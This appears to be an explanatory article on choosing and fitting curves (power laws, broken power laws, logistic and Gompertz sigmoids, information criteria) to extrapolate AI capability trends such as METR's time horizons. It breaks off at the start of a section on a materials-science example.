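# Choosing curves to extrapolate AI capability trends, and telling a plateau from noise

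## What is being fitted, and what an extrapolation assumes

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually work from the scores of perhaps a dozen AI models (trained systems such as GPT-5), along with each model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it (its training compute). They fit a curve, meaning a formula with a few unknown constants, to these points and extend it to predict what the next tenfold increase in training compute, or the next two years, will bring. Most reasonable curves give similar values between the known points (interpolation), but past the last point (extrapolation) the prediction can depend on the formula as much as on the data.

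### Two kinds of trend

In a controlled scaling experiment, researchers train a family of AI models using one recipe (the same architecture, type of data and training procedure) and vary only the model size, the amount of data or the compute. They then give every model the same test. If results improve as the varied quantity increases, the researchers know the increase caused the improvement, because they changed nothing else. Extrapolating this trend assumes that the recipe will keep working at sizes nobody has tried, and that the relation between scale and result will keep the same form.

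A frontier trend plots the best released AI models against release date, with nothing else held fixed. Between one point and the next, developers change their training recipes and spend more money, and evaluators change their tests, so the date is a proxy for all of these changes.

The best-known frontier trend comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, and its test has changed more than once. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new evaluation software, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 AI models it had scored before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The estimates moved, but most stayed within the old error bars. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the measurements again in November. That update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according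 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. METR has also not scored every leading model. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and names three recent ones that it had not scored.

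Plotting scores against dates also doesn't show what drives the trend. METR spent eleven weeks studying how the AI company Anthropic develops its models, and concluded that the models' benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI itself. If that is right, what was driving progress changed, and nobody could have seen this in a plot of scores against dates until the scores began rising faster.

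### What stands on the vertical axis

Scaling experiments on language models usually measure loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token; at 1/4 the loss is 2 bits. A lower loss means better predictions. Loss cannot go below zero, and in practice the lowest achievable loss is above zero because even the best reader could not predict every next word of ordinary text.

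Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. It runs from 0 to 100%, but on four-option multiple choice the useful range starts at 25%, because random guessing scores that on average.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, place it within item-response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from which questions each test-taker got right. The index has no built-in ceiling. It also has no natural unit, so a score of 150 does not mean "twice as capable" as 75. Growth rates are easier to use than raw scores. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI gets 16.4 points a year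 since August 2025 from an internal version of the index, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the gap between them is weak evidence of acceleration. A ratio of two growth rates on the same index is more reliable because it does not depend on the unit. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is a ratio of this kind, computed on Anthropic's own version of ECI.

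METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon must be positive and has no upper limit in principle, but the test used to estimate it can only measure up to a limit. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November 2026.

Horizons nearly always appear on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 4 minutes to 8 minutes is as tall as the step from 4 hours to 8 hours. A straight line plotted against a linear date axis therefore means exponential growth, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. On a linear axis tall enough to fit Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, GPT-4's 4 minutes would be indistinguishable from zero. Compute usually gets a logarithmic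 axis too, so each tenfold increase takes up the same width as the one before, although it adds ten times as much compute.

A straight line can describe a bounded quantity only over a limited range. If three successive AI models score 60%, 70% and 80%, the line through their scores reaches 110% three models later.

### From pass and fail to a horizon

The time horizon is itself the product of a fitted curve, so METR's famous chart involves two fits, one after the other. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, from one-second decisions to jobs of 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of these and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, t. (For 21 tasks they relied on estimates.) Then they ran each AI model about eight times on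 every task, inside software that gave it tools, and scored each run as a pass or a failure. To the results of each AI model they fitted

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and h and β are constants to be fitted. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = ½. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

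If an AI model has h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, each doubling of task length lowers the argument of σ by 0.6. Its success rate is σ(1.2), or about 77%, on a 30-minute task, which is two doublings shorter than h, and 23% on an 8-hour task, which is two doublings longer. An 80% success rate requires an argument of 1.39. The task must then be 2.3 doublings shorter than h, so the 80% horizon is roughly 24 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found.

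The fitting procedure is logistic regression, which finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The curve has only two constants per AI model, which limits the shapes it can take. In a later note for METR on the method's limits, one of the paper's main authors points out that an AI model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks, because the curve has no separate constants for its top and bottom.

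An AI model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes and still completed several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* opens by describing the horizon as the longest task a model can do, but gives the correct procedure further down. A horizon measured on one kind of work also may not hold for another. The METR note puts horizons on visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than on software. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Extrapolating the horizon predicts success on tasks like those in the test, and applying that prediction to jobs requires a further argument.

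This first fit does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means the exponential rise on METR's chart comes from the results, not the method. Only the second fit, which is the one people extrapolate, uses dates.

### Least squares, and a curve that fits too well

For the second fit, Kwa and colleagues drew a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The standard method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the vertical gap between a point and the line. Because the residuals here are differences of logarithms, missing by a factor of two counts the same at 2 seconds as at 2 hours. The slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

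R-squared (R²) is the usual measure of how closely a curve fits the data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared distances of the points from their average. A value of 1 means the curve passes through every point, and 0 means it fits no better than a flat line at the average. When Kwa and colleagues related the average success rate on each task to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, R² was about 0.8, so task length accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in success between tasks.

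A high R² does not guarantee a good forecast. Suppose the true horizon of the best AI models doubles every six months, and an evaluator measures the horizons of five of these models with errors of up to about 30%. Someone then fits the logarithms of the measured values with both a straight line, which has two constants, and a fourth-degree polynomial, which has five.

| Months since start | True horizon (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Straight line (minutes) | Five-constant curve (minutes) |
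|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 8.7 | 7 |
| 12 | 16 | 21 | 17 | 21 |
| 18 | 32 | 26 | 34 | 26 |
| 24 | 64 | 79 | 67 | 79 |
| 30 (forecast) | 128 | – | 134 | about 108,000 |

The line misses every measured point and has an R² of 0.96. The polynomial passes through all five points, so its R² is exactly 1, but six months later it predicts about 1,800 hours when the true value is a little over two. The polynomial is overfitted. Its extra constants reproduce the measurement errors, and no data constrain it past the last point. Adding a constant to a curve can never lower R² on the data used for fitting, so that R² can't be used to detect overfitting.

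### How noisy a single score is

Whether a wiggle in the data deserves a constant of its own depends on how large the measurement error is. For a plain benchmark score there is a simple formula. If an AI model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score (its typical distance from the score that unlimited questions of the same kind would give) is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

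A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

That formula assumes the questions are independent, but the 228 tasks in METR's later set belong to 79 families of related tasks. For an AI model that passes half of them, the formula gives a standard error of 3.3 points with n = 228. If each family behaved like a single question, it would give 5.6. METR also reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third, so rerunning those two thirds adds almost no information. This is why Kwa and colleagues computed their error bars by resampling the data 10,000 times at three levels: families,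 then tasks within them, then runs.

The resulting intervals for single AI models are wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee quotes a range of 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 hours. The slope of the trend is much more certain than any single point on it, because the AI models are mostly tested on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the horizons rise together and the slope stays roughly the same.

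### The choices left to the extrapolator

The analyst has to choose the curve's shape and, separately, its complexity, because the fitting method chooses neither. People already disagree about whether the shape for METR's trend should be a straight line on the logarithmic axis or something that bends. How complex the curve can be depends on how many constants a dozen noisy points can support.

The forecast also depends on the window of data used to fit the trend. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that METR's November update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a human working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and grows at that pace for two years, it multiplies by about 100, to about two years of full-time work. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured over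 2019 to 2025, it multiplies by about 11.5, to just under three months of work. Both forecasts are straight lines on a log scale and differ only in slope. A short window picks up recent changes faster but rests on fewer points. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it contained only seven frontier AI models.

The last decision is when to conclude that the trend has ended, and error bars computed from past data don't cover it. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval accounted for the limited number of tasks, runs and AI models, but not for future changes in the trend or differences between the test and real work, which they said made up most of their uncertainty.

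## The candidate curves and what each implies beyond the data

A straight line through the logarithms of time horizons is one of many candidate curves. Most of the others come from scaling experiments, where x is whatever the researchers increase (compute, data or the size of the AI model) and y is usually a loss or an error rate, so lower is better. They differ mainly in how many constants they have and in how they behave when x is very large.

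### Power laws

The simplest is the power law:

y = a·x^(−b)

A power law has the form y = a·x^(−b), where y is the error at scale x, a is the error at x = 1, and b sets how quickly the error falls. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−b). If one tenfold increase takes the error from 40% to 20%, then b is 0.30, and the next two take it to 10% and 5%. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, because log y = log a − b·log x. It has no floor above zero, so the extrapolated error gets arbitrarily close to zero as x grows.

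A language model's loss can't fall to zero, so researchers often add a constant c, which gives a power law with a floor:

y = c + a·x^(−b)

If the floor is 10%, a curve of this kind through the same two points, 40% and 20%, continues to 13.3% and then 11.1%, and never falls below 10%. The curve without a floor also passes exactly through both points, but a hundredfold beyond them it predicts an error of 5% rather than 11.1%. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces the version with a floor to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues on training data and test error. Later researchers found that it also described the effects of model size and compute.

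The shifted power law has one more constant, d, which delays the improvement:

y = c + a·(x + d)^(−b)

While x is much smaller than d, x + d barely changes, so the error stays near its starting value of c + a·d^(−b), which can represent random guessing. Once x is much larger than d, the shift has little effect and the error approaches the floor c as before.

### Why power laws cannot bend or turn back

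Real results sometimes follow shapes that none of these three curves can reproduce. The error can fall slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, with an inflection point in the middle. It can also rise for a while as scale increases, as in double descent, where the error falls, rises and then falls again as an AI model grows.

The derivatives show why power laws can't do either. For the shifted power law, with a and b positive, the slope is

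−ab·(x + d)^(−b−1)

This is negative for every positive x, so the error can only fall. The slope itself changes at the rate

ab(b + 1)·(x + d)^(−b−2)

The second derivative is always positive, so the curve falls fastest at the start and each extra unit of x brings a smaller gain than the one before. The curve therefore has no inflection point, since the second derivative would have to pass through zero there. The same is true of the power law with a floor, where d is zero, and of the plain power law, where c is zero too.

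Inflections occur in practice. Caballero and colleagues trained a small neural network to add four-digit numbers, varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008, and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. The averaged results had an inflection, which is very unlikely to be noise with that many runs.

The proof applies only to linear axes. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a shifted power law looks S-shaped, with a flat stretch near the chance level, a steep middle and another flat stretch near the floor. An S on such a chart therefore doesn't prove that the gain per unit of compute ever sped up.

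### A chance level, a floor and breaks

Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed a curve with a limit at each end. In the letters used here it is

(y − F)/(G − y)^k = a·x^(−b)

where G is the error rate of random guessing, F is the floor, and k allows the curve to leave G at a different rate from the one at which it approaches F. For very small x the right-hand side is huge, which forces y towards G. For very large x it is close to zero, which forces y towards F.

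This curve can have an inflection on ordinary axes. Caballero and colleagues give an example with G = 75% (the error from guessing on four-option questions), F = 25%, k = 1, a = 1 and b = 2. The error falls faster and faster until x is about 0.58, where it is 62.5%, and then falls more slowly. The error still can't return to a value it has already passed, because solving the equation for x gives exactly one x for each value of y.

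Caballero and colleagues allow reversals as well. Their smoothly broken power law consists of several power laws joined end to end, and with a single break it reads

y = c + a·x^(−b₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−b₁·f)

Well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is a power law with exponent b₀. Well above d, the bracket behaves like (x/d)^(−b₁), so the exponent becomes b₀ + b₁. The constant f sets how sharp the change is. Small values give a corner and large values give a wide bend. Each further break multiplies the formula by another bracket with three constants, for the change of slope, the position and the sharpness. The formula therefore has six constants with one break and nine with two.

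If b₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than b₀, the error starts to rise at the break. A second break can make it fall again, and Caballero and colleagues used two breaks to fit a double-descent curve.

The curve is an ordinary power law beyond its last break, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the data contain that break. Suppose b₀ = 0.1 and a sharp break at x = 1,000 adds b₁ = 0.4. Leaving the floor aside, raising x from 1,000 to 1,000,000 will cut the error by a factor of about 32, but an analyst with no data above 1,000 will expect it only to halve the error.

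Fitting the extra constants also requires more data. The GPT-3 paper reports results for eight model sizes, and Caballero and colleagues fitted their curve to the smallest seven to predict the largest. This worked on tasks with little noise from run to run, but they thought accurate extrapolation on many other tasks would require considerably more than seven points.

### Contests on held-out larger scales

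A broken power law with enough breaks can follow any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a close fit is no evidence in its favour. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had already argued that researchers should judge curves by their extrapolation error, and had released a benchmark of 90 evaluation tasks for doing so. In their own tests, their method extrapolated more accurately than earlier ones.

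Caballero and colleagues then used the benchmark to compare five curves. On each task they fitted the curves to results from smaller training sets and scored them on results from larger ones. The 72 vision tasks measured the errors of six pretrained models on four image collections, after each model saw a few labelled examples per category. The 20 language tasks covered translation, next-word prediction and questions from the BIG-Bench benchmark. The table gives the share of tasks on which each curve extrapolated best.

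| Curve | Vision tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.78% | 10% |
| Power law with a floor | 4.17% | 5% |
| Shifted power law | 9.72% | 10% |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | 13.89% | 0% |
| Broken power law | 69.44% | 75% |

On some tasks, the broken power law had much lower error than the other curves. On one ImageNet task, its root mean squared log error was 0.007, compared with 0.031 for the curve of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and 0.127 for the plain power law. On this measure, 0.05 means a typical miss of about 5%. The broken law had the lowest error outright on 15 of the 18 ImageNet tasks, but on only 8 of the 18 tasks from Caltech101, another image collection. On a language task about converting units, it had the highest error of the five curves, about seven times that of the shifted power law.

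In most of the vision tasks, the power law with a floor scored exactly the same as the one without. The fit probably set the floor to zero because the smaller-scale results showed no sign of one. Including a constant for the floor therefore doesn't guarantee a useful forecast of it.

Caballero's group proposed the broken law, ran the comparison it won, and chose how to fit it. But the scores for the other four curves came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, so Caballero's group can't have fitted those curves carelessly. The broken law also had more constants than any rival, but that doesn't guarantee a better score on held-out points, where an overfitted curve does worse.

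The second contest involved curves with several inputs. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, wanted to predict results when model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate all change together. The usual curve for two inputs adds one power law for each:

y = c + a₁·x₁^(−b₁) + a₂·x₂^(−b₂)

Their building block is instead a broken power law with several inputs. With two inputs and one break, it is

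K = b·x₁^(−c₁)·x₂^(−c₂) · (1 + (x₁^(g₁)·x₂^(g₂)/d)^|1/f|)^(−f)

The break falls where x₁^(g₁)·x₂^(g₂) equals d, so adding data can shift the model size at which the trend changes. The Unified Neural Scaling Law combines many such blocks:

y = a₀ + 1/(1/(Q + V) + 1/a₂)

Here a₀ is the floor. Q is a sum of blocks, with separate terms for when a single input limits performance. V represents overfitting, which matters when training repeats data. The fraction is almost equal to Q + V when Q + V is small and levels off at a₂ when Q + V is huge, so the reciprocals limit how bad performance can get.

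This curve extrapolated best on 60.87% of 23 vision tasks and 88.89% of nine language tasks. These percentages can't be compared with those from 2022, because both the tasks and the other curves tested were different. Only two of the other curves were not derived from the unified law. They were the sum of power laws above and a version by Muennighoff and colleagues that allows for repeated data, and neither was best on any task. The remaining three were simplified versions of the unified law, so the comparison mainly tested which of its parts were worth including.

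Caballero and colleagues prove that all three cut-down versions, like the full law, can approximate any continuous positive curve as closely as one likes, given unlimited breaks. The versions still extrapolated very differently. On commonsense questions answered by recurrent networks (which read text one word at a time), the version with the least structure missed by about 30%. Adding a floor and separate terms for each input reduced the miss to about 1%. Caballero and colleagues credit the built-in structure, and they are probably right, but the fitted curves may have had different numbers of constants, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of structure. It does show that an analyst can't judge how well a curve will extrapolate just by knowing how flexible it is.

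### Curves for bounded scores

Accuracy can't go above 100%, and a curve for it should respect that. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k the speed and t₀ the inflection point, which always lies at half the ceiling. The Gompertz curve is also S-shaped but lopsided:

y = L·exp(−e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A Gompertz curve reaches its inflection point at L/e, or about 37% of its ceiling L, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. It takes almost 1.6 times as long to go from 50% to 90% of its ceiling as from 10% to 50%, while a logistic curve takes the same time for both.

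A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling and a Gompertz curve at about 37% of its ceiling, so the choice between them makes a large difference to a forecast of the ceiling. If yearly gains on a benchmark peak when the score is 37%, a logistic curve puts the ceiling at 74% and a Gompertz curve puts it at about 100%. Before the peak, fitting either curve reveals little about the ceiling. A logistic curve's proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is the score and L is the ceiling, so at a tenth of its ceiling it is still growing at 90% of the rate of a pure exponential.

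For multiple-choice tests, analysts can add a chance level g, which gives y = g + (L − g)/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). They can also fix L at 100% in advance, which leaves one fewer constant to estimate but is a mistake if the answer key has errors.

### A fitted ceiling in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used it to train AI models on mathematics. Every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate R on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve:

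R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

C is compute in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the AI model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve in log C. It is also the curve of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues with k = 1, flipped because a higher pass rate is better.

The obvious alternative was a power law with a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B. Khatri and colleagues rejected it because R has no lower limit as C shrinks, so fitting the curve requires discarding early results, and their longest run had only about 75 measurements to fit. The estimated ceiling also changed with the range of results they used. Fitted to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law put the ceiling at a pass rate of 1.0. When they dropped everything below 5,000 GPU-hours, it fell to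 0.74. The sigmoid (the S-shaped curve above) gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

At high compute the two curves are practically the same, because the sigmoid approaches a power law once C is much larger than M. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law only to results between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, it gave the right ceiling. But the sigmoid also describes the early part of training, so early results help to locate the ceiling.

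When the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, the new results stayed close to the curve fitted up to 50,000. For a larger AI model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours also successfully predicted results up to 45,000. These tests are easier than they sound, because each forecast covered only the last part of the climb, when the curve was already flattening. Putting the published constants into the formula shows that the smaller model had already made about 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. The larger model had made about 90% at 16,000 and would reach 98% at 45,000.

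Repeating a training run three times changed the fitted ceiling by at most 0.015 either way, and Khatri and colleagues adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. They searched only for sigmoids with ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so the sigmoid's error could not have been as large as the power law's. The best-fitting ceiling was well inside that range, so the limits probably didn't produce it.

A ceiling of this kind applies only to one training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of their early baseline, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The recipe changes from one frontier model to the next, so a ceiling fitted to past models may not hold for the next one.

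Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the same sigmoid with a curve that has no ceiling:

R = R₀ + B·log(C/C₀)

A straight line adds the same number of points for every doubling of compute, so it eventually passes 100%. Cheng and colleagues fitted this line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps with an average R² above 0.99, and on many tests they were almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid had predicted. The forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, had tested theirs on problems of the same kind as the training problems.

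Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation for the similar fits. In a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, training mostly makes the AI model more likely to pick a strategy that works. If that probability changes by at most 30 percentage points, both curves stay within 1% of the true path.

### Curves for trends over time

The simplest curves over calendar time t are linear growth, y = y₀ + g·t, and exponential growth, y = y₀·2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction s, then N doublings take T·(1 − (1 − s)^N)/s, and infinitely many take only T/s. A saturating trend, such as a logistic curve, slows down and approaches a ceiling.

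In the table, each of these curves starts at a time horizon of 40 hours and doubles over the next 3.6 months, which roughly matches the figures reported for GPT-6 Astra. The faster-than-exponential curve has s = 0.1, and the logistic curve has an arbitrary ceiling of 1,000 hours.

| Months from now | Linear (hours) | Logistic (hours) | Exponential (hours) | Faster than exponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
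| 3.6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 12 | 173 | 326 | 403 | 576 |
| 24 | 307 | 849 | about 4,100 | about 55,000 |
| 36 | 440 | 985 | about 41,000 | infinite |

A curve that becomes infinite on some date must usually fail before then, as it would for compute or revenue. An infinite time horizon could be meaningful, though, because an AI model that completed more than half of tasks at every length would have no finite 50% horizon. Some faster-than-exponential curves never become infinite. For example, if the logarithm of y is an upward-curving quadratic function of time, growth keeps speeding up but y is finite on every date.

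The same progress can also follow different curves in different units. If METR's time horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm rises linearly, and by METR's formula the success rate on tasks of any fixed length follows a logistic curve. The AI model in the earlier example, with a horizon of 2 hours and β = 0.6, completes about 14% of 16-hour tasks. Three doublings of its horizon bring this to 50%, and three more to 86%. From then on, a benchmark of 16-hour tasks would show smaller and smaller gains while the horizon kept doubling at the same pace.

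### What a change of axis does

An analyst can fit a curve to accuracy itself, its logarithm, the logarithm of the error rate, or the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Least squares minimises the sum of squared gaps on the chosen axis, so the choice of axis determines which misses count most. In each row below, the curve is one percentage point too low.

| Observed accuracy | Curve | Gap in log accuracy | Gap in log error rate | Gap in log-odds |
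|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.105 | 0.011 | 0.116 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.703 |

On a plain accuracy axis, all four misses count the same. On the log-odds axis, the miss at 99% is almost 18 times as large as the one at 50%, so a least-squares fit counts it about 300 times as much. A fit to log accuracy gives the most weight to the weakest AI models, while a fit to the log error rate gives the most weight to the strongest.

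Giving some extra weight to scores near 0 and 100% is reasonable because they contain less noise. On 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points at 50% and 0.4 points at 99%. But an unweighted fit in log-odds gives these scores too much weight. The standard error in log-odds is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which is five times as large at 99% as at 50%, so the noisiest values have the most influence. A perfect score has infinite log-odds and can't be included unless the analyst adjusts it. Dividing each gap between score and curve by its standard error avoids most of the problem, as does fitting the passes and failures directly, which METR does for each AI model.

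The two contests used logarithmic scores, which depend on the ratio of the predicted error rate to the actual one. They penalized predicting 2% when the truth was 1% as much as predicting 40% when it was 20%. In 2022, Caballero and colleagues fitted their curves with a slightly different measure, adding 1 to both the predicted and the actual value before taking logarithms to keep the calculation stable. With that measure, a miss of one percentage point at an error rate of 2% counts about 1.5 times as much as one at 50%, compared with 25 times for a plain logarithm. For the unified law, they added only a tiny constant, so the fit and the score weighted errors in almost the same way.

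Straightening a curve can also add an assumption. To compare the efficiency of several training recipes, Khatri and colleagues rearranged their sigmoid into a straight line with slope B on logarithmic axes. The rearranged quantity contains A − R, the distance to the ceiling, so they first had to fix A, and they used its average over all the runs. Near the ceiling, small differences in the measured pass rate have a large effect on the plotted value. If A is 0.645, raising the pass rate from 0.63 to 0.64 reduces the distance from 0.015 to 0.005, which roughly triples the plotted value.

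## How complex the curve should be

A power law with a floor has three constants, and each break adds three more. Extra constants never worsen the fit to past results. But the analyst has to estimate all of them from the same few noisy points, so each extra constant makes the forecast more sensitive to errors in those points.

This sensitivity grows with distance from the data. Suppose the true trend is straight on a logarithmic axis, and an evaluator takes 12 evenly spaced measurements with independent errors of typical size σ. The table gives the standard error of three fitted curves, in multiples of σ.

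| Curve | Constants | Typical value at the 12 points | At the last point | Six steps past the last point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 3.4 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 12 |

Within the data, the cubic is only slightly worse than the line, but six steps past the end of the data its error is 12 times the line's. If each measurement is off by about 30%, the line's forecast is typically off by about 30%, the parabola's by a factor of 2.5, and the cubic's by a factor of about 25.

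A curve with too few constants can be systematically wrong. If the true trend bends, for example, a straight line will miss in the same direction however many points the analyst collects. Statisticians call this error "bias" and a curve's sensitivity to noise "variance". Choosing a curve's complexity means trading one against the other.

### Penalties for extra constants

An information criterion is a score that adds a penalty for each constant to the misfit. The analyst computes it for every candidate curve and keeps the one with the lowest value. The usual choices are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), its small-sample version (AICc) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a least-squares fit whose errors are normally distributed with constant size, the formulas are

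AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals, and k is the number of estimated constants, including the noise variance. Only differences in score between curves matter.

AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict fresh measurements at the same dates or scales. The curve matches the data it was fitted to more closely than it would match fresh measurements, because its constants partly reproduce the noise. The penalty 2k corrects for this, but the correction is too weak when n is small compared with k, so AICc strengthens it.

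If all the candidate curves were equally plausible beforehand, the one with the lowest BIC is approximately the one most likely to have produced the data. If the true curve is among the candidates and there is enough data, it will almost certainly have the lowest BIC, but a curve with too many constants will sometimes still have the lowest AIC. Neither criterion estimates the error of a forecast beyond the data.

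Suppose the time horizons of 12 AI models lie near a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but an analyst suspects that the slope changed partway. The straight line has three parameters (k = 3), which are level, slope and noise variance. A line with one abrupt change of slope has k = 5, adding the date of the break and the slope after it. The full AICc penalty is 6 + 24/8 = 9 for the straight line and 10 + 60/6 = 20 for the broken one. The broken line therefore has the lower AICc only if its squared misfit is less than 40% of the straight line's (e^(−11/12) ≈ 0.40). Under BIC, the broken line's penalty is larger by only 2·ln 12, or about 5, so its squared misfit only has to be less than about 66% of the straight line's.

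The table shows how much the squared error must fall to justify the extra constants. The second row covers adding one smooth break to a power law with a floor.

| Change, with 12 points | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 constants to 5 | 28% | 34% | 60% |
| From 4 constants to 7 | 39% | 46% | 91% |

If the abrupt break halves the squared misfit, then, AIC and BIC both favour the broken line and AICc favours the straight one.

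This is the reverse of the usual rule of thumb that BIC is stricter. That rule is about plain AIC, whose penalty of 2 per constant is smaller than BIC's ln n when n, the number of points, is at least 8. AICc adds a term that is large in small samples, and in the first row's comparison it makes AICc stricter than BIC up to 22 points. Forecasters who fit a curve to a dozen frontier AI models are well within that range.

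The AICc comparison also depends on whether k counts the noise variance. Leaving it out would lower the required fall in the first row from 60% to 50%. The choice doesn't affect the AIC or BIC comparison, because counting the variance adds the same penalty to both curves.

With very few points the criteria can fail completely. The five-constant polynomial that passed through all five measured horizons in the earlier example has a misfit of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so choosing by either AIC or BIC would mean accepting that polynomial and its forecast of 1,800 hours. AICc doesn't apply there, because the denominator of its correction term is negative. With 12 points AICc applies to a power law with a floor and two breaks, but to justify the second break, the squared misfit would have to fall to less than a ten-millionth of its value with one break.

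### A break chosen from seven points

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) had even less data in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*. They trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven training sets that doubled in size from 2,500 to 160,000 materials. They used AICc to compare a power law, a power law with a floor and two versions of a broken power law.

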